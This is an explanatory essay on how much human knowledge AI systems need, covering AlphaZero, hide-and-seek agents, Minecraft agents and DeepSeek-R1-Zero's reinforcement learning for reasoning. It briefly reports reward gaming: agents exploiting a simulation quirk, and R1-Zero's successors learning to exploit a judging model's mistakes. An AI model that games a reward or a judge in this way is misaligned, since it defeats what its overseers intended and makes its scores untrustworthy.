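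The rule discovered on the 57 Atari games also worked in environments not used to discover it, which had very different inputs and actions. It outperformed many existing learning rules, and the results improved when the researchers added more varied environments.

This is much stronger evidence than AutoML-Zero that a machine can find a good learning algorithm, and it weakens Steven Byrnes's case that people will have to write one. But gradient descent still improved the second network, and people chose the environments and rewards. Oh and colleagues tested the rule mainly on video games, so they did not combine all the removals of human input in one system. Nobody has shown, for example, that an AlphaZero with a discovered learning rule and no built-in search could master Go.

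### Innate knowledge under another name?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought DeepMind had exaggerated how much human input it had removed. The papers described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) proposed treating the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of its innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience.

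AlphaGo Zero had a good deal in the other three categories. Its designers built in the tree search, the rules, the board and a convolutional network. Marcus pointed out that this machinery was more specific to board games than anything a human baby could plausibly have at birth. The designers, one of whom was Fan Hui, knew what to build in because they knew a lot about Go.

Marcus also compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which was not given the rules of its games and did not use tree search. He assumed that this simpler system could not have mastered Go, and concluded that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to having the rules and tree search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go, failed and not reported it, but his only reason was that the experiment would have been easy.

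A defender of DeepMind can reply that this structure is generic. Silver and colleagues had already described AlphaZero's search as general-purpose. Tree search compares moves but contains no information about which ones are good, and the same search worked for three games. Convolution suits Go because nearby stones matter most and a pattern usually means the same thing anywhere on the board. AlphaZero also mastered chess, even though convolution suits it less well, since a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns move only forward.

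Later results support both sides. Marcus had complained that DeepMind had not reported how its board-game method did on Atari, and had predicted that the method was unlikely to do as well if DeepMind really removed the human knowledge. MuZero did not use the rules in its search, yet it played board games just as well and set records on Atari. However, it kept tree search and convolution, the parts he considered most important. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the search in MuZero's training on the game *Ms. Pac-Man* with a standard learning method, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score.

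Without search, the final AlphaGo Zero loses 2,130 Elo points in the table above. The network alone, which learned Go entirely through self-play, is still nearly as strong as the complete program that defeated the European champion.

Marcus was right that AlphaGo Zero had hints, since built-in structure is a kind of hint, but the reply is also right that they revealed very little about how to play well. Which point matters more depends on how much the same few hints would help with other problems. Marcus expected each kind of task to need its own hints, such as a grasp of other people's intentions for Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances. He admitted that this was the weaker half of his argument, because nobody had systematically tested which innate knowledge helps across many problems.

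He also rejected the idea that a machine could avoid innate knowledge by evolving, because evolution, he wrote, is itself a way of building knowledge in. That fairly describes what a chick inherits. But it doesn't mean people have to build the knowledge in, and DiscoRL is a small example of a machine doing some of it.

### What a board game provides

The largest hint may be the choice of problem. Go has three features that make self-play work and that most real-world problems lack.

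A program can simulate Go exactly, so it won't learn anything false from simulation errors. At an hour each, 4.9 million games would take people about 560 years to play one after another, but a computer can play them in three days. The search also depends on the simulation, because it needs to try moves and undo them. MuZero learned its own simulator for planning, but it needed millions of real games to do so. A robot learning to cook, or a program learning to govern a town, would have to act in a world where experiments are slow and some mistakes are permanent.

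Every finished game also has an undisputed winner, though AlphaGo Zero's designers had to adopt a special scoring method to guarantee this in Go. Nobody has such a method for deciding whether an essay is wise or a scientific theory is worth pursuing. If a reward only roughly matches the goal, a machine may learn to earn the reward without achieving the goal.

The third advantage is an opponent of equal strength, which the learner can provide by copying itself. This produces a curriculum that nobody has to design. But many valuable tasks, such as finding a cure for a disease, have no opponent and are no easier for a beginner. AlphaGo Zero's method applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything. MuZero did not address games such as poker, in which players hide their cards.

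Through self-play, a player also learns only what helps it win. A player that keeps improving at Go forever will not learn to speak unless speaking helps it win. So self-play is more likely to lead to general capability in a world where many different abilities help a player win.

### Hide-and-seek in a richer world

OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents that played hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the opposite. At the start of each game, the hiders had some time to prepare while the seekers could not move. The agents received no reward for touching a box or ramp, but they did receive a penalty for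 straying too far from the arena.

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them. It took the seekers another 75 million games to discover that they could use a ramp to climb in. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there.

By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not expected. The simulation made this possible by letting an agent push itself along while holding the box beneath it. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

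Each new strategy created a problem for the other team, much as rivals do for each other in natural evolution. This competition worked better than curiosity, which rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. The curious agents moved the boxes a lot only if people first specified that box positions were what mattered. When everything about the situation counted, they mostly left the boxes alone. Pak and colleagues' simulated chicks, which also learned from a reward for novelty, had a similar weakness.

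The agents still had plenty of help. They received the position, speed and size of everything in view as numbers, so they did not have to learn to see objects. During training, a second network that evaluated their progress received information about the whole arena. The results also depended on small design choices. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the layout less from game to game, and changing who could unlock an object could greatly increase the number of games the agents needed.

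What the agents learned did not transfer very well to other tasks. Baker and colleagues gave them five tests in the same kind of world and compared them with agents trained by curiosity and with untrained agents. The hide-and-seek players learned slightly faster and did slightly better on three tests. In another, an agent watched boxes disappear behind a wall and had to track how many went to each side. The hide-and-seek players did slightly worse at this than the curious agents, although they had trained entirely on hiding and finding things. On the last test, building a shelter around an object, they learned a little more slowly than the untrained agents, even though they had built shelters in millions of games.

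Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game for the agents to reuse them elsewhere. They also doubt that a seventh strategy would appear unless someone made the arena richer, because its few kinds of object allow only a limited number of ways to hide.

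## The Minecraft diamond: a distant goal with and without human play

Minecraft is a much richer world than the hide-and-seek arena, with more than 400 kinds of item and a new landscape for every game. In Go, self-play makes the task easier for a beginner because the opponent makes mistakes too, but a player looking for a diamond has no such opponent. OpenAI first had a program learn from videos of people playing, then trained it to find diamonds. Google DeepMind later trained a program to find them without showing it any human play.

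### Twelve steps in the right order

A player starts with nothing and has to break a tree to get a log. From logs he makes planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe lets him mine cobblestone, which he needs for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. With these he can mine iron ore, smelt it into ingots and make an iron pickaxe, the tool he needs for diamonds. Diamonds lie deep underground, often near lava. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get one, or 24,000 actions at 20 a second.

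A program that acts at random will almost certainly fail at the first step, which is getting a log. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that a player facing a tree must hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions to get one. If a program has a one-in-two chance of pressing the button at each action, its chance of pressing it 60 times in a row is (1/2)<sup>60</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>18</sup>.

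The later steps multiply the difficulty. Suppose that *n* steps must happen in order, and that a program acting at random manages each one with probability *p* in any game in which it has completed the earlier ones. If only the last step earns a reward, the average number of games before the first reward is

$$\frac{1}{p^n}.$$

Completing twelve steps, with a one-in-ten chance at each, would take an average of a trillion games, or 57 million years of half-hour games. A thirteenth step would raise that to 570 million years.

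If every step earns a reward, and the program can reliably repeat a step once rewarded for it, it needs at most about *n*/*p* games on average, which is 120, or 60 hours of play. A thirteenth step adds only ten games. This is optimistic, because real programs need many successes to learn anything. But even if each step took a hundred successes, the total would be only 12,000 games. Rewards along the way make the number of attempts needed add up across steps instead of multiplying, much as they did for the digital organisms in Avida.

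### Learning from people first

Online Minecraft videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while a computer recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer a player's actions from the video frames before and after them. It identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. The researchers used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second network on the labeled video to imitate the players.

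After training by imitation alone, the network made a crafting table about once every five hours, whereas the contractors made more than five an hour. The researchers then trained it on videos of people starting new games, and finally by reinforcement learning in about 1.4 million ten-minute games. They worked backwards from a diamond pickaxe to decide which items to reward, and gave larger rewards for later items.

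The finished program made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players who were trying to make a diamond pickaxe reached these three goals in 57%, 15% and 12% of games, respectively.

When reinforcement learning began from random weights instead, the program earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably, so the rewards for later steps did little to help it. The researchers ran this experiment only once, but the failure fits the calculation for the first log.

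Human examples remained useful after the first step. A program that started from the general video network, without the extra videos of newly started games, learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces but not to smelt iron. The researchers also penalised the program during reinforcement learning for straying too far from the imitator's play. Without this penalty, it learned only to collect logs and make planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think it forgot the later steps before it could be rewarded for them.

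Rewards can also teach a program behavior that makes later steps harder. The quickest way to get cobblestone after making a wooden pickaxe is to dig straight down, but a player who does this leaves behind the crafting table needed for the next tool. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that imitating people helped because they generally plan ahead and keep tools they will need later.

### Learning inside an imagined game

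DeepMind's program, DreamerV3, learned only from its own play. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its three networks. The first, the world model, compresses what the program sees into a list of numbers. It then predicts how each action will change the list, what reward will follow and whether the game will end. Unlike MuZero's model, it must also reconstruct the picture from the list.

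The other two networks learn from short sequences that the world model imagines, about 15 steps long, each starting from a situation the program has really met. One of them, the actor, chooses actions. The other, the critic, estimates the total future reward

$$R_t=\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\tau}r_{t+\tau},$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ is 0.997, so a reward counts for slightly less with every step of delay. The critic's estimates let the actor take account of rewards beyond the end of the imagined sequence. The program then plays the real game with its improved actor, and the new experience corrects the world model.

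Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies, and each found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. Each copy trained for about nine days on one graphics processor. Programs trained with three other methods, PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA, found no diamonds under the same conditions, although some made iron pickaxes.

DreamerV3 was still far from reliable. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that DreamerV3 succeeded in 0.4% of games at the end of training. It reached an average of 9.1 of the twelve milestones, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA and 5.1 for PPO.

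The learning method contained little or nothing about Minecraft. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including robot control and Atari games, and Danijar Hafner said in Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* that the team had built the whole algorithm without the diamond in mind. The method also depends less on rewards than most. In tests on 14 tasks, it did much worse when the researchers stopped it from learning by reconstructing its observations than when they stopped rewards from shaping the world model. Most of what it learned about its surroundings therefore came from observations rather than rewards.

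### Without human data, but with hints

Hafner said that DreamerV3 could improve "without a human having to tell it exactly what to do". This is accurate, but people did use rewards to tell it which things were worth doing. In every game, it earned +1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items, the last of which was the diamond. The diamond is the measure of success, so the other eleven rewards are hints about how to reach it.

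These hints contain little information. Choosing eleven items out of 400 takes about 70 bits, and the list doesn't include instructions for obtaining them. The list is still a more specific hint than the rewards in Avida, which did not single out one path.

DreamerV3 probably needed the milestones. With γ at 0.997, a reward 17 seconds away keeps about 37% of its value, but one 24,000 steps away keeps only 5 parts in 10<sup>32</sup>. Even if DreamerV3 had found a diamond by chance, the critic would have given almost no credit to the first log. Hafner and colleagues did not report a run that rewarded only the diamond, which would have been the most direct test of whether the milestones were necessary.

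DreamerV3 also played an easier version of the game. It chose among 25 actions, including single commands for making each tool, whereas OpenAI's program had to make them by dragging items around a menu with the mouse. DreamerV3 received the contents of its inventory as numbers, along with a record of the items it had already obtained in that game. Blocks broke within a few steps instead of requiring a long press.

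Hafner and colleagues defend the last change by calculating that a program choosing at random among 25 actions would have a probability of about 10<sup>−560</sup> of holding the right button for 400 steps. They argue that holding down a button isn't what makes Minecraft interesting, and that a program could not discover it without prior knowledge of how people use computers. Baker and colleagues give a much lower figure of 60 steps for a log, but even then the probability would be about 10<sup>−84</sup>.

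That is a reasonable way to study exploration, but the two experiments therefore don't show that DreamerV3 could do without everything the human videos supplied. OpenAI's program also had rewards for intermediate items, and from random weights it failed at the first log. PPO, a close relative of the method OpenAI used, averaged five milestones from scratch in DeepMind's easier game. So the changes to the game seem to have replaced much of what the videos taught about the early steps. They don't explain why DreamerV3 found diamonds, because PPO had the same changes and milestones and found none.

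### Newer results

DeepMind's next version, Dreamer 4, went back to learning from human play. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of OpenAI's recordings of contractors playing Minecraft, and did not let it play the game itself until the final test. They wanted a method suited to robots, for which trial and error can be slow and dangerous. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from the recordings, imitated the players, and then improved by practising inside the model.

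| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | About 70,000 hours of video, plus contractor recordings | None | 2,541 hours of recordings |
| Practice in the real game | 16.8 billion steps | 100 million steps | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | 25 simplified actions | Mouse and keyboard |
| Length of a game | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Games with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

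The results in the last row can't be ranked fairly because the programs played for different lengths of time and with different controls. VPT had two advantages over DreamerV3: human video and about 170 times as much practice in the real game.

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games. Practising inside the model worked better than imitation alone, and the improvement was larger for harder items. But the researchers still supplied intermediate goals. They defined 20 tasks, rewarded each one in training, and gave the program a fixed sequence of tasks to follow during the test.

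A machine can also write the milestones. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses a Minecraft-like world that gives a reward only for the diamond, and a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) adds rewards for intermediate steps. People no longer have to write the list, but the foundation model still brings in human knowledge, as AutoScaffold's hint-writing model did.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) reports that an agent called Mirror, which received no milestone rewards, made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of games after about 10 million steps. DreamerV3 did so in 1.7% of games at the same stage, even though it had the advantage of task rewards, simplified crafting and faster block breaking. Neither program had found a diamond by then. The result suggests that a program can learn to make an iron pickaxe without a reward for each tool, but doesn't show whether a program could do so without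 any examples.

### What human players already know

Even a complete beginner at Minecraft knows that trees contain wood and that people dig for minerals. This knowledge may partly explain why an expert who finds a diamond in 20 minutes seems to learn far faster than any of these programs. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps in a simpler game. Without any explanation, players had to take a key to a door, using ladders and platforms and avoiding spikes and an enemy.

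The researchers changed how things looked without changing how the game worked, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects looked like plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Objects had misleading looks, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes |
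| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes |
| All these clues hidden at once | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With every clue hidden, players died 40 times on average instead of about three, and moved around almost at random. Many gave up on this version even when offered more pay, so the 20-minute figure may understate its difficulty.

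The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game to test one that received an extra reward for curiosity. The program needed about 4 million actions whether or not the researchers disguised the objects. People needed about 3,000 actions normally and 6,500 with the disguise. The program slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, taking nearly twice as long. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which tends by design to treat similar-looking things alike.

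So human players do bring hints to the game, and they do worse when those hints stop working. But even with the disguise, people needed about 600 times fewer actions than the program. Some of this advantage must come from knowledge that the disguise left intact, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When the researchers turned gravity sideways or reversed the keys in the full game, people took about three minutes instead of 1.8. People may also learn better from each attempt, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

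It also does not show where the players' knowledge came from. Dubey and colleagues note that babies have a basic idea of objects by two months and later learn to recognise particular objects and their uses. The knowledge that appears earliest was also the most useful in the game, but early knowledge can be innate or learned.

Prior knowledge can also hurt people's performance. In another small game, the researchers placed a robot near a princess and hid extra rewards in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

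## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning trained by reward on top of human text

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason about difficult mathematics through reinforcement learning, without any human examples of reasoning at that stage. Pretraining had already taught the model to predict text that people wrote, so it started with a great deal of knowledge, as people do when they start an unfamiliar video game. This pretraining makes it hard to judge whether R1-Zero's success is evidence that a machine can work out how to reason by itself.

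### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Companies usually then train such a model on examples of good answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the researchers skipped this stage because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) later published a version of the paper in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

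The training problems had answers that a program could check. They included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, and thousands of science questions and logic puzzles. For mathematics, the checker compared the model's final answer with the known one. For programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. The instructions required the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following this format, but nothing for the quality of the reasoning.

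DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method that Liao and colleagues analysed. It sampled 16 attempts at each problem and scored them against one another. Training lasted 10,400 steps of 32 problems each.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. During training, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which is well above the average human competitor's score. When the researchers took its most common answer to each problem, it scored 86.7%. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

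The model's answers also became much longer. They contained five to seven times as many words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait", which often signal reconsideration. In one example, R1-Zero stops partway through an algebra problem, writes that it has had an "aha moment", and goes back over its steps. The training did not reward checking itself. The model checked its work more because attempts that included checks were more likely to end in a correct answer.

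The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after about 8,000 steps. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both accuracy and length jumped. So the researchers' change may account for some of the late development.

Reinforcement learning did much less for abilities it didn't reward. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score rose only from 87.1% to 88.8%, although it had little room to rise. On a test of following instructions, the score fell from 58.6% to 46.6%. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Most of its general capability therefore came from pretraining the base model, which DeepSeek had earlier reported took about 2.7 million GPU hours, compared with about 101,000 for the reinforcement learning.

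### Where the reasoning came from

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the base model was trained on text from web pages and e-books. This text included a lot of mathematics and code, so it contained many examples of people working through problems. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The paper explains that this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then select and strengthen the good ones.

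To test whether R1-Zero had simply copied its style of reasoning from other reasoning models, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI presented its first reasoning model. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version that Alibaba had trained in the usual way to follow instructions. This result did not require leaked output from reasoning models, though it may have required human mathematics.

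The base model also had to be good enough. In early experiments, DeepSeek tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Qwen2-Math did better. It was just as small, but Alibaba had specialised it in mathematics, which suggests that the right pretraining can partly make up for size.

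*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) investigated what a base model needs to improve through reinforcement learning. The study compared two models with about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

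The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: verifying results, backtracking from an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Its score then rose as it verified and backtracked more often.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of examples that displayed them, written by another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens made almost no difference, so the gain did not come merely from writing more.

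Llama improved just as much from examples in which every final answer was wrong as from correct ones. The examples helped by showing Llama how to search for an answer, and it could then find the answers by trial and error. This is a much smaller hint than a set of correct solutions, but without it Llama achieved only half as much with the same rewards.

Pretraining can also supply these habits. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that showed them, had a language model rewrite the pages as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on the resulting 8.3 million tokens. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. Training on the same amount of mathematical text without the habits helped little.

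These experiments used one game and two small models, and other tasks may require other habits. Still, they offer a good explanation of R1-Zero's "aha moment". Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model sometimes does already, and a model pretrained on human text will sometimes imitate a person who notices a mistake. The result is close to Hillis's 1988 prediction that a thinking network would need an inoculation of human knowledge.

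### New abilities or more reliable ones?

The rise in R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 77.9% doesn't show how many more problems it became able to solve. A model that solves every problem in one of six attempts scores about 17%. If training raises that to four of five attempts, the model scores 80% without solving any problem it couldn't solve before.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two kinds of improvement. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@*k*, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts. The table shows the results as they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems.

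| Training steps | Solved in one attempt, on average | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The trained model was four times as likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but given 256 attempts it solved slightly fewer problems than the original. The same was true on problems held back from training. Another comparison used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The trained model solved 19 at least once, and the original solved those and four more. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns in programming and in problems with pictures. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but can make it lose some of the rarer ones.

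AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so the original model could have guessed some of them correctly. To check for this, the researchers removed the easily guessed problems and read the successful solutions to the hardest of the rest. For five of six problems they could judge clearly, the original model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

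Yue and colleagues contrast these models with AlphaGo Zero, which started with random play and kept finding better moves. There are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in a Go position, so a language model that started from nothing would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by keeping the model close to sensible text. But it also keeps the model close to familiar solutions, since most attempts that stray from them are nonsense and earn no reward.

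#### What would count as a new ability?

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. By this definition, reinforcement learning adds an ability only if the original model could never solve the problem. The definition is hard to use because language models normally give every next token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts almost any model would eventually write almost any solution. Yue and colleagues concede this, and say that what matters is how many attempts are realistic.

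With a realistic limit on attempts, the difference between a new ability and a more reliable one becomes less clear. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is about one in 4,000. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve the 20-step problem 36% of the time. A problem that was out of practical reach has become fairly easy, although the model has learned no new kind of step.

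*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in much this way, by perfecting small steps the model can already take. Some evidence suggests that the steps have to be practised together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared models that practised skills separately with models that practised tasks combining them, and found that separate practice was not enough. But a model that has practised some combinations can sometimes form others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could solve problems with more numbers, and with arrangements of operations not seen in training.

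#### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Later experiments have produced mixed results. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found the same pattern on the AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model, where the original version caught up with the trained one after enough attempts. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the trained version stayed ahead throughout. On logic puzzles that probably appear less often in pretraining text than mathematics does, reinforcement learning increased the number of problems that models of both sizes could solve.

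*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the original models had often already trained on solutions to the problems used in reinforcement learning, which left little to discover. When reinforcement learning was applied straight after pretraining, the model improved whether it had one attempt at each problem or 32. Earlier training on solutions can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had also skipped that stage.

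*KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained to search for information did better in two attempts than its original model did in sixteen. The gain is large, but allowing the original model only sixteen attempts is a lenient test, since the original models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with their trained versions.

Training for longer might also matter. The 450 steps in the table above are less than a twentieth of R1-Zero's 10,400. Supporters of longer training point to ProRL, which uses more steps, a wide variety of tasks and occasional resets of the model that training must stay close to. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL as evidence that models can learn to solve puzzles they had done badly on. In contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that gave its models 64 attempts at each of 30 problems. The original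 model solved 20 and the trained one 19, and the team cancelled a planned longer run. The team had not tried ProRL, so its decision is little evidence of whether that method works.

Yue and colleagues seem right about short training on familiar mathematics, but their result doesn't seem to be a general limit. The outcome depends on the model, the task and the training, and above all on whether the model ever earns a reward on problems it can't yet solve.

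### When every attempt fails

The scoring rule that R1-Zero used shows why this matters. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for attempt *i*, the strength with which training encourages or discourages that attempt is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If four attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. The next table shows the scores for other results.

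| Correct attempts out of 16 | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 0 | none to score | 0 |

If only one of the 16 attempts succeeds, the method pushes the model strongly towards it. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero. An attempt that was one mistake away from the answer then gets the same score as gibberish. R1-Zero went through its problems only 1.6 times on average, so it would probably have learned nothing from a problem it could solve once in 10,000 attempts.

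A hint can help by making the first success more likely, as in Liao and colleagues' experiment. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used very few hints. They let a model try each problem up to 256 times to find the limit of its ability, then trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to ten problems it could barely solve and ten it just failed to solve. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times, so the model saw worked solutions to only 60 problems.

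Cai and colleagues' method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Their method also chose the practice problems more carefully, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the 60 solutions.

Sun and colleagues gave a model partial credit instead of showing it solutions. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 online game in which players build machines that sort robots by their coloured patterns. They invented a new programming notation and new puzzles for the game, so that no model could have seen the answers in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none in 128 attempts.

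As the formula predicts, the model made no progress when it was rewarded only for complete solutions. Rewarding it for the share of test cases that each program passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, and fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. Training worked when it started with partial credit and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved all of the new puzzles in that family.

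This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a language model something it couldn't do before. It is also strong evidence that hints help, because the same model learned nothing from the same puzzles without partial credit. The warm-up resembles the rewards for simpler functions in Avida. But the ability it produced was quite narrow. In a related set of programming tasks, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar elements, but usually failed when a problem needed a different kind of idea.

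Partial credit is easy to give in programming because a computer can run the tests. For mathematical reasoning, DeepSeek tried rewarding intermediate steps but gave up because it was hard to define a step and hard to judge whether one was correct. When another model did the judging, R1-Zero's successors could learn to exploit the judging model's mistakes. The theory of intermediate targets assumes a trainer who can grade each step reliably, and for most reasoning none is available.

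*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes training a model on prompts that included wrong, mismatched drafts from a weaker model. When given many attempts, the trained model solved more problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, although the 2024 problems did not show the same pattern. As with Gandhi and colleagues' wrong answers, a hint with wrong content can apparently still help by changing how a model approaches a problem.

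Complete solutions from a better reasoner still help a model most. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The same base model scored 72.6% after learning from solutions written mostly by R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek-R1's discoveries served as hints for the Qwen model, as earlier signers' discoveries did for later signers in Managua. Yue and colleagues likewise found that learning from a stronger model's solutions, unlike reinforcement learning, increased the number of problems a model could solve.

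### Models that write their own problems

R1-Zero's final stage needed no human reasoning, but it still relied on tens of thousands of problems and answers that people had collected. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removed those problems and answers as well. A pretrained language model invents small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A computer runs every proposed program to make sure that it works, is safe and always gives the same result. The computer can then check the model's answers without human help.

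The system also rewards the model for proposing tasks that it solves only some of the time, with larger rewards for harder ones. Tasks that it always or never solves earn no reward. This keeps practice close to the edge of the model's ability, much as an equal opponent does in Go, and avoids groups of attempts that all fail.

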